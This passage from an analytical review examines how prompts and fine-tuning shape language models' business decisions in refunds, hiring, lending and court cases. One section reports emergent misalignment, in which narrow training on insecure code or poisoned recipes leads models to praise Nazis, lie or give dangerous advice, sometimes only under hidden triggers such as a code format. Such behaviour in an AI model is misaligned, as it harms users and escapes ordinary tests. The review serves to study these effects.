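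A trait that had a clear effect on its own had very little effect within a full description of a person. In models not yet trained as assistants, it kept only 2% to 10% of its strength. Suppose a model chooses the cautious answer 60% of the time when the prompt describes a cautious person and 40% when it describes a bold one. If the trait keeps 5% of its strength (on the log-odds scale that Zhou and colleagues used), the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to about one. The small effects were sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and traits may keep more of their strength in assistants. Even so, a firm that tests "be strict about late claims" in a two-line prompt has little reason to expect the same effect in a three-page prompt.

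Zhou and colleagues also studied how training as an assistant changes a model's response to each attribute. For each attribute and type of question, they fitted a multiplier (2 if training doubled the effect) and used it to predict the effects on new questions. In all six families tested, multipliers measured with a new wording of the prompt gave better predictions than rescaled multipliers from the old wording. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often worsened the predictions less.

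Multipliers borrowed from another model family did worse still. In 40 of 42 combinations, they predicted less accurately than a single multiplier for all attributes, and a more flexible way of borrowing them gave no significant benefit. A supplier's evidence that an instruction works on one model is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the model a firm uses.

Training also had uneven effects. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of training as an assistant strengthened an attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. Fine-tuning a model toward a firm's values could likewise make it respond more strongly to some parts of the system prompt and less to others, though Zhou and colleagues did not test such training.

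### Cost, access and reversal

Cost is a weak argument against fine-tuning a small model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh estimate that all their experiments cost about $900 and took 24 hours on graphics processors. A prompt needs no training, but the model has to process it with every request, and a prompt that targets the values at stake also needs a second model to pick those values each time. For a busy refund desk, these running costs could eventually exceed the price of a training run. The audit is probably the larger expense, and every method needs one.

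Karvonen and Marks could edit the four open-weight models but not Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o, because editing requires access to the weights. A firm that uses one of those three services for hiring would have only the instructions that failed, unless the supplier offers fine-tuning. It could remove names and pronouns from résumés before submitting them, but the college test shows that other details can still reveal a candidate's race. The firm could at least measure the gap by comparing decisions on matched pairs of résumés, using its full prompt.

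All three methods are easy to reverse, but a prompt is the easiest to change by accident, because anyone who can edit the text can alter the model's decisions without retraining it. A firm that relies on a prompt should record each version and repeat at least part of the audit after every edit, even one that looks minor.

No experiment has compared fine-tuning with the other methods on decisions under added context. Researchers could easily adapt the hiring test to do this. They could fine-tune the same four open-weight models to give matched résumés the same answer, using only the simple prompt, and then add Meta's description and the top-10% rule. If the gap stayed closed and the interview rate stayed near its target, fine-tuning would have an advantage that neither the anti-bias instructions nor the internal edit has shown.

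Until then, a targeted prompt is the sensible first attempt for most firms, provided they test it inside the full system prompt. If the prompt misses the target, the advice experiment suggests keeping it and adding fine-tuning. The second audit should then test the two together, because training may have changed how the model responds to the prompt.

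## Matching a court's and a lender's past decisions

A firm that has never written down how it weighs hardship against lateness could infer a target profile from its refund staff's past decisions. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tried this with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and with German consumer loans. They only prompted the models and did not fine-tune them, so their study can show how to measure a match with past decisions, but not whether fine-tuning would produce one.

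### Estimating the weights

Weller and Barkett describe each case as a list of cues, such as a long delay or the lack of a lawyer, and fit a logistic regression to the organisation's decisions. For the court, it has this form:

P(violation) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × cue 1 + β₂ × cue 2 + …)

The function σ, which also appears in the DPO loss, turns the score in brackets into a probability. Each cue has its own weight β, and β₀ sets how readily the court finds a violation overall. The regression uses a ridge penalty on large weights so that a cue found in only a few cases doesn't get an extreme weight.

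They then give a language model the same cases and fit the same regression to its decisions, ignoring whatever reasons it offers. To compare the two lists of weights, they use cosine similarity:

cosine = sum of (court's weight × model's weight for each cue) / (length of court's list × length of model's list)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A cosine of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

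### Right outcomes from the wrong factors

Suppose that only two cues matter in fair-trial cases, a long delay and the lack of a lawyer, and that each counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The court gives delay a weight of 3 and the lack of a lawyer a weight of 1, while the model gives delay a weight of 1 and the lack of a lawyer a weight of 3.

| Case | Court's score | Court: chance of violation | Model's score | Model: chance of violation |
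|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay, no lawyer | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |
| Long delay, lawyer | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| No delay, no lawyer | −2 | 12% | 2 | 88% |
| No delay, lawyer | −4 | 2% | −4 | 2% |

If 90 of 100 past cases belong in the first or last row, and the model and the organisation both choose the likelier outcome, they agree 90% of the time, so the model would look good in an audit of outcomes alone. If the two cues favour different outcomes in half of next year's cases, agreement drops to 50%. The cosine, (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6, gives some advance warning of this drop.

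That warning depends entirely on the ten cases in which the cues diverged. Without them, the regression couldn't separate the cues' effects. It would split the weight evenly between the cues for both the court and the model, and the cosine would be 1. A firm auditing a refund model should therefore add invented claims in which lateness, price and hardship vary separately, and have its staff decide them too.

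Earlier research on the same court found shortcuts of this kind. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, examined a dataset with 7,000 training cases. The court had rejected about 2,600 of these as inadmissible, without considering their merits, and the dataset labelled them "non-violation". Nearly all of them opened with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, so the word "represented" helped to predict the label. The length of the text and the country accused also helped, although none of these features has any bearing on whether a trial was fair.

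### The court cases

Weller and Barkett used 1,000 decisions on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, and ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles.

Without guidance, the models' cosines ranged from −0.211 to 0.844, and neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would match the court. In a second condition, the prompt stated the court's estimated policy by describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. These are the five models for which Weller and Barkett give the size of the change:

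| Model | Cosine without guidance | Cosine with the court's policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |

Only the first three gains were statistically significant. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 also started near zero, at 0.083 and 0.062, and neither improved significantly. Weller and Barkett therefore overstate the result when they say the prompt "reliably" closes the gap for poorly matched models, although the prompt had a very large effect on two of the four worst.

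A third prompt showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.755, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had matched the court almost as well as any model, fell from 0.842 to about 0.5. A firm that gives a model this kind of feedback should audit it again, even if it was already close to the target.

Across the ten models and three prompts, a closer match in weights correlated with more accurate decisions (r = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Much of this is arithmetic, because if the cues are independent and on the same scale, the cosine similarity between the court's weights and the model's equals the correlation between their scores. Similar weights therefore almost have to produce similar decisions. The result is a useful check on the method, but weak evidence about how courts differ from other organisations.

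The estimated policy also captures only part of what the court does. Given one case with a violation and one without, the regression ranks them correctly about 71% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini achieved the best match, but it also coded the cues, which may have given it an advantage, though Grok did almost as well. T.Y.S.S and colleagues point out that court staff finalise the statement of facts only after the decision, so its wording may reflect the outcome. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* that 40 of the 1,045 cases labelled as non-violations in the collection Weller and Barkett drew on had the wrong label.

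Namazov and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the court's outcomes and extracted the passages that drove its predictions. These differed substantially from the passages legal experts considered relevant. Estimated weights have a similar limitation, because they describe which facts correlate with a decision and may leave out the court's reasons.

### The loans

In the second half of the study, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loans with 20 cues such as duration, amount and employment. They evaluated five models on 600 of the loans, half labelled good risks and half bad. A regression on the cues classified 71.5% correctly.

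| Model | Cosine without guidance | Cosine with the policy in the prompt | Accuracy without guidance | Rated a good risk without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 0.207 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | −0.056 | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 0.076 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 52.5% | 5.5% |

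Weller and Barkett conclude that weights and accuracy are related differently in the two settings. The correlation for the loans was 0.77, but it dropped to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. However, accuracy was near 50%, as expected when weights are unrelated to the target. Every model's match to the target was around zero, so these data can't show whether a close match would have made the decisions more accurate.

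The lending results show that the cosine doesn't measure how strict a model is. DeepSeek rated 5.5% of borrowers as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini 68%, yet their cosines differed by only 0.058. A refund model could weigh every factor exactly as the staff do and still approve far too many claims, so the firm has to check the approval rate separately. Feedback on the approval rate can also overshoot. When told that it approved too few loans compared with the historical 70%, Grok rated 99.5% of borrowers as good risks.

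In the regression on the loan data, two variables covering attributes that discrimination law protects carried weight: the combined variable for sex and marital status accounted for 0.16 of the total, and foreign-worker status for 0.13. Without guidance, the models gave them average weights of 0.08 and 0.11. When the prompt stated the policy, the models put more weight on legitimate cues. The weight on the checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on sex and marital status stayed about the same, and the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models.

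Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance to the lender's use of protected attributes, possibly a result of safety training. But these figures are shares, so a large rise in one cue's share has to reduce others. Employment tenure, property and housing had about as much weight in the target as the protected attributes did. If the shares of those three cues also failed to rise, the effect would not be specific to sex or nationality. Weller and Barkett leave that test to future work. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although that cue's share of the model's fitted weights fell to 0.03 once the prompt stated the policy.

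A more basic problem is that the dataset doesn't record the lender's decisions. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, everyone in the dataset had already received a loan. *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected version of the data, explains that the label records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. The weights on sex and nationality therefore reflect which borrowers repaid, and can't show whether loan officers discriminated, because the data omits the applicants they rejected.

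The variables are also unreliable. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex. The 1994 release, which Weller and Barkett cite, reverses the coding for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of borrowers appear to be German. Category names don't affect a regression's predictions, but they can affect a language model's. If the prompts used the 1994 labels, some of the models' poor accuracy may come from false descriptions of the borrowers.

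### When past practice is the wrong target

A lender's past decisions may well encode discrimination, though these loans can't show it. Suppose a bank approved 70% of men and 50% of women with the same finances. A model that matched the bank's record perfectly would reproduce the 20-point gap. To remove the gap, the bank could approve 50%, 60% or 70% of both groups, and the record doesn't determine which. Deleting sex from the applications may not remove the gap, as the college test showed for race.

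Weller and Barkett name three possible targets (historical practice, the organisation's stated ethical commitments and current regulation) but don't choose among them. They suggest using the method to adjust a model when the past policy is legitimate, and as an audit when it is contested. For most firms, the audit should come first. For example, a regression on old refund decisions could show a firm, before it trains a model, that its staff gave better treatment to customers who threatened a bad review.

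Staff practice can be better than the written policy, though. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares language models' legal analysis with the European court's judgments. In one case, the court accepted that large numbers of printouts sent to prisoners could hide outside communications and threaten prison security. The models missed this practical concern. Refund staff may likewise have a good reason for distrusting a certain kind of receipt, even if no policy mentions it. The firm should ask them before removing that factor from the target.

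Whoever has authority over the refund policy and answers for its results should make the decision, within the law. Leaving it to the engineers who prepare the training data would make old habits the default. Broestl and colleagues suggest that a firm could also use an "adversarial" assistant, trained on cases in which the firm's values conflict, to question whether a decision reflects those values. They warn that managers may defer too much to its objections. Such an assistant would be more useful while managers are choosing the target than at the refund desk, where a customer is waiting for an answer.

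### Business decisions with vendors' models

A firm may choose a legitimate target and find that its vendor has trained the model to favour something else. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that better prompting cannot solve this problem. The title refers to the range of recommendations a model can produce after its vendor has trained it toward values such as safety and honesty.

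Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. Option A serves a business aim, such as lower costs, and option B fits the values that vendors say they train for. In one dilemma, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can continue production (A) or halt it (B). Park gave the models each dilemma on its own and with three kinds of pressure toward A: shareholders demanding profit, impending bankruptcy, or competitors who had already chosen A. The models had to answer with a single letter, and Park collected 50 answers for each version.

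He tested small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. A "reversal" means a model favoured B without pressure but chose it less than half the time under pressure. The averages in the table cover only the dilemmas in which the model did not favour A at the start.

| Model | Dilemmas included | Chose B without pressure | Chose B under pressure | Reversals |
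|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before assistant training | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama, after assistant training | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

Park interprets the fall in reversals from the first Llama to the second as a loss of flexibility. But the untrained Llama chose between the two options almost evenly, so tiny changes could count as reversals. In a dilemma about a promotion shortlist, its share of B answers fell from 52% to 48%, a difference of two answers in 50. GPT-5 mini's average moved by 26 points, compared with the untrained Llama's 15, but its reversal rate was much lower because it started at 100%.

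Park also derives how far a model's choices have to move before they reverse. If p is the probability of B without pressure, the minimum distance is:

½ × ln(0.5 / p) + ½ × ln(0.5 / (1 − p))

This is about 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. Reversal is possible only if the vendor's training leaves the model at least this much room. Nobody can observe this room, so a firm can't use the formula to rule out a reversal. Without pressure, GPT-5 mini chose B every time in all 20 dilemmas, but at least one of the three short prompts reversed its choice in eight of them.

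### Whether better prompts could have worked

Park's results show large differences between vendors. In dilemmas about suppliers and contractors, GPT-5 mini reversed its decision in seven of nine tests and Claude in one. Neither reversed its decision in any test concerning physical safety or honesty. A firm whose policy depends on such decisions should test the models on them before choosing a vendor.

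His broader claim needs evidence that no reasonable prompt would work, and three prompts aren't enough to show that. In a dilemma about whether to make an optional data field compulsory, GPT-5 mini still chose B 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned shareholder pressure or the threat of bankruptcy, but 0% of the time when it included the sentence about competitors. Anyone who tried only the first two prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't change its recommendation. The sentence about competitors made the trained Llama choose B more often in nine dilemmas, so it was a poor test of whether that model could be moved toward A.

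None of the prompts stated a policy or gave a reason why A was right in that case. Park kept them simple to measure the models' defaults. A good adviser might also refuse to change its mind about rising contamination just because competitors had. A fairer test would state the firm's rule, explain it, and add a relevant fact, such as a laboratory report that the contaminant is harmless. The court study shows that an explicit policy can make a large difference, at least for some models.

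In Park's second experiment, which did not test prompts, the two Llama models ranked five stakeholder groups in eight decisions. The model without assistant training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%, while the model with it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. The training changed the default ranking, but a firm could still ask for a different one. The default also depends on the task, since in Foster and Rawski's audit a Llama model of the same size gave consumers the smallest weight of four groups.

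### Whether the limit applies to fine-tuning

Park confines his claim to organisations that can't change a model's weights. His Llama comparison is evidence that training can change these decisions. In nine of the ten dilemmas in which the untrained model did not favour B, the trained one did. Another round of training might reverse those changes.

Other experiments support this. Fine-tuning stopped Lu and colleagues' self-interested agent from returning cooperation, which a prompt had failed to do. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a similar step after the developer's alignment training that teaches Qwen3-32B to replace biased forecasts of stock returns with rational ones. Both concern tasks that a vendor has little reason to protect from change. It is uncertain whether fine-tuning would work as well on decisions about safety or disclosure, and a vendor that sells fine-tuning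 as a service may block training examples about such decisions.

Researchers could find out by training the Llama assistant to choose A in the dilemmas about suppliers and contractors, where a firm might legitimately prefer lower costs, and then testing it on all 20 dilemmas. They should look most closely at the one about contaminated food, in case the training has also changed decisions about people's safety, as it seemed to in Foster and Rawski's profit model.

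## Narrow training that changed other behaviour, and whether a change lasts

A firm that trains its refund model to be stricter expects it to answer delivery questions as before. Foster and Rawski's profit-trained manager chose to sacrifice two employees for money and scored higher on psychopathy, which suggests that other behaviour may not stay the same. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, tested whether training a model to behave ethically also changes how much financial risk it takes.

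### Ethical training and a ten-dollar bet

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on 178 questions with answers that were harmless, helpful or honest. In one example, the assistant refuses to explain how to make a bomb. They trained four versions of Mistral, one on each principle and one on all three. Training on all three raised Mistral's share of ethical answers to held-out questions from about half to at least 95%.

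In one of the investment tasks, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet earns 0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = $0.155 on average, so betting all $10 gives the highest average winnings. In a second task, the model picks one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70. In a third, it rates from 0 to 10 how much it would put in a share index fund instead of Treasury bonds. The table shows Mistral's averages over 100 replies.

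| Version of Mistral | Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble chosen (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | Share fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Trained for honesty | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| Trained for all three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

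The combined version bet less than a fifth as much as the original. With $100 available, the original bet $58.75 and the combined version bet nothing. The other versions were less consistent, and training for helpfulness or honesty increased the amount put in the share fund. Yet all four retrained versions described themselves as risk-averse in every one of 100 replies.

Ouyang and colleagues also told each version to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The combined version bet nothing in all three cases. The researchers interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk that prompts can't easily override. But when choosing among gambles, it picked the second-safest every time, even when told to be risk-averse, so it may have stopped responding to the instruction rather than become cautious. The harmlessness version followed the instruction closely, betting $9.00 as a risk-lover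 and $0.10 as a risk-averse agent.

Across the five models, a 10-point rise in the ethics score went with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk-taking, depending on the task. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90%, hardly changed on either measure. The calculation uses more than 2,000 replies per task, but from only five retrained models. None of the main comparisons includes a model trained on 178 ordinary questions, such as questions about geography, so the shift could partly result from fine-tuning on a small set of short answers. Mistral also got worse at some general tasks, and its score on identifying sentiment fell from 70% to 17%.

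### The effect on investment forecasts

The researchers then gave the Mistral versions 9,348 transcripts of earnings calls from large American companies. For each passage, each version judged how the company planned to change its capital spending, on a scale from −1 (a substantial decrease) to 1 (a substantial increase). The original model's average score was 0.124. Training on a single principle reduced it to between 0.009 and 0.050, and training on all three reduced it to 0.001.

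Ouyang and colleagues warn that such a model could lead a firm to invest too little. However, the model scored 0 both when it predicted no change and when it replied that the passage contained no relevant information. A model trained to be honest might give that reply more often, which would make it less useful for forecasting but not more pessimistic.

They also report that training on one principle improved the prediction of actual spending, while training on all three did not. The improvement was tiny. Together with the company's past spending, size and other characteristics, each version's scores explained the same share of the variation in spending, 87.3% after rounding.

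Training a planning assistant only to stop giving harmful advice could also make it predict almost no growth in investment. An organisation could easily detect this by asking the assistant the same investment questions before and after training.

### Training one value and getting others

Training a model on one value can also lead it to express closely related ones. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train eight open-weight models on 15 values, one at a time. For each value, they selected pairs of answers from existing preference data in which only one answer expressed it, and marked that answer as preferred. Models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and those trained for creativity also expressed innovation, side effects that few firms would object to.

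Other changes were harder to predict. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made the models refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception did. Training for any of the 15 values, including violence, made the models more likely to express empathy and validate what users said. A refund model trained for fairness might become more likely to tell customers they are right to be upset. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so a standard ability test would not have detected these changes.

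Arora and colleagues measured these side effects by comparing the original models with fine-tuned versions that also had a system prompt telling them to express the value. The prompt probably contributed a great deal. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the average share of replies expressing the target value rose from 2.8% to 4.5% with fine-tuning alone, to 42.9% with the prompt alone, and to 48.8% with both. Testing the original models with the prompt would show how much of the extra validation comes from fine-tuning.

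Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used supervised fine-tuning to give models values from Schwartz's list, such as benevolence or achievement. These models were more prone to harmful behaviour than models without fine-tuning. On standard safety tests, however, they were only slightly riskier than models that had received other kinds of fine-tuning, which suggests that much of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself.

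Choi and colleagues attribute the remaining risk to the values themselves, because the models do write in line with them, which can make harmful replies worse. To reduce this risk, they propose adding instructions to the prompt. Arora and colleagues found that some values increase refusals. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the groups used different values and training methods, and only Arora and colleagues prompted their models to be, for example, honest or law-abiding.

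### Insecure code and answers about other subjects

The most serious known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

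The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. The well-known rate of about 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen before seeing any answers, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure answers to the same programming requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control's answers were identical to the harmful ones, so the effect of training depended on the context of the request as well as on the code.

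### Which models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, having each model complete each of 240 unfinished sentences three times. One sentence began with somebody betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

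GPT-4o again became misaligned, but the only open-weight models that did so in both training runs were DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion). Three others were significantly affected in only one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four models tested. The results are compatible because those four were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Most of the experiments on organisational values used small models, so they may underestimate this risk for a firm that fine-tunes a much larger one.

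Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to training that continues after the model has learned the task. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code control. In five of the seven affected runs, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this copy was from step 8 of 40.

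A firm could do the same by running its side-effect tests on several saved copies, not just the final one. The tests would need to be demanding, because a copy can pass this criterion with an effect too small to detect. When prompts were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Competing explanations

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment through a persona, a consistent character that the model plays. A model that supplies flawed code without a warning resembles somebody who doesn't care about the user, and training may strengthen that whole character rather than the single habit. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that the broad change is easier for the model to learn than the narrow one. The control in which users had a legitimate reason to request insecure code fits this explanation,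 since somebody who writes such code at a teacher's request need not have bad intentions.

The size of the effect may also depend on what the model was like before the narrow training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it (correlation −0.60), which suggests that the training weakens existing good behaviour, though they acknowledge that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal signals before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

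The same study tested several training schedules and found no run that both had clearly better alignment and learned its training examples equally well, which complicates the overtraining explanation. Stopping early may work because the model hasn't finished learning the examples. That is a reasonable trade for many firms, but not for one whose refund model must closely match a numerical target.

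Other researchers question how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites the objection that developers rarely train on one narrow kind of data and that experiments should mix in harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested such mixtures, and the results were only partly reassuring.

### When ordinary tests find nothing

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless and without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

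The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its reply like code.

| Training data | GPT-4o, no prompt | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, no prompt | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
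| 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The original control with legitimate requests also turned out to produce some misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues worded questions like the control's training examples, GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the rate for the secure-code control stayed near zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which the control with legitimate requests was significantly more misaligned than the original model, though the rates were well below 1%.

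Real business data can contain bad examples too. If 100 of a firm's 2,000 past refund decisions wrongly told customers that they had no legal rights, 5% of the decisions would be flawed. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment in the code format when only 5% of the training data were insecure code. Nobody has tested whether flawed refund decisions have this effect, but removing dishonest examples before training is easy to justify anyway. The second audit should also include unrelated questions in exactly the same format as the training claims.

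### Separating a side effect from chance

Suppose a firm wants to know whether training for strictness has made its model less likely to mention customers' legal rights. It needs the original model for comparison, and also a copy trained on neutral data. For the neutral data, the firm can use the same claims with the original model's own decisions, much as Nie and colleagues trained their control on unchanged survey answers. It should then repeat both kinds of training, because the order of the examples and other random choices can affect the result. These figures are invented:

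| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 80% |
| Trained on neutral decisions | 66% | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| Trained on strict decisions | 61% | 65% | 69% | 65% |

Without the neutral copies, the firm would blame strictness for the whole 15-point fall. In the table, 10 of those points appear to come from retraining itself. Strictness may not explain the other 5 either, because copies with identical training data differ by up to 8 points. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because softening the strict decisions would recover at most 5 points, while adding examples that mention legal rights might recover more.

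Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that harmless fine-tuning alone increased harmful replies by about 6.5% in one class of models. They therefore define emergent misalignment as the difference between the copy trained on insecure code and the copy trained on secure code, rather than the difference from the original model.

Ouyang and colleagues collected up to 500 replies per task from each retrained model. This measures each model precisely but can't show whether a second training run would produce the same shift. Results can differ widely between runs. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, nine copies of GPT-4.1 were trained on the same data, which included answers in the character of Hitler. Under a system prompt that asked only for funny role-play, some copies never gave Hitler's name as their own, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

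### Which training sets a model's values

Whether a firm's change to a model lasts depends partly on the kind of training that follows. *Value Drifts* tracked small Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o estimate the probabilities that each answer was for, against or neutral on the issue. Drift is the change in these probabilities from the start to the end of a training stage.

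Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. On immigration, the neutral share of one Llama model's answers rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks written by a language model, instead became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions, but in each case the model shifted toward the most common stance in its training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

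The researchers slightly overstate their case when they conclude that later training on popular preference data barely moved the models. One method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had shifted support for immigration.

To test whether the data were responsible, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting answer was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO, which stops strengthening the preference once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised it by 0.15. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the earlier model, did not change it.

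The contrast between the answers therefore matters a lot for DPO, but it can't be the whole explanation. PPO and SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.11 and 0.18 with the ordinary preference data, although the starting models may have differed. DPO also moved the model only partway towards the preferred answers when they went against what supervised fine-tuning had taught.

The two studies that varied β, the DPO setting that limits how far a model drifts from its reference model, disagree about its effect. *Value Drifts* reports that a larger β allowed more change, while Arora and colleagues found that it allowed less. After they trained models to express fairness, 82% of replies did so with β at 0.01, compared with 39% at 0.9. Their result matches the usual description of DPO, but a firm would do better to try several settings of β than to rely on either study.

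### Later training on ordinary work

For the refund desk, the decisive experiment would be to train a model toward a target profile, train it again on routine work such as answering questions about new products, and then repeat the refund audit. None of the studies described so far retrained a model on routine work after a desired change in its values. Whether such a change would survive that training is an open question, and the available evidence is indirect.

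The Alpaca result gives some reason for concern, because training on everyday tasks unintentionally shifted the models' opinions. But those models had not yet been trained as assistants, so their opinions may have been easier to change than a finished model's. Opinions on immigration are also very different from decisions about refunds.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a sequence closer to the one in question, though the change they wanted to remove was harmful. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards, almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With the code format, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model. The general training had removed nearly all of the earlier change, and what remained appeared mainly when prompts resembled the insecure-code training data.

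A wanted change could fade in the same way. The refund model might stay somewhat strict on claims written in the familiar format but lose that strictness when a customer explains the problem in a long email. An audit in the familiar format would then overstate how much of the change had survived.

Including refund claims in the later training may not fully prevent this. The recipe experiment suggests the model could still learn to apply each lesson only where the wording resembles the training text it came from, so some refund examples should also be long emails.
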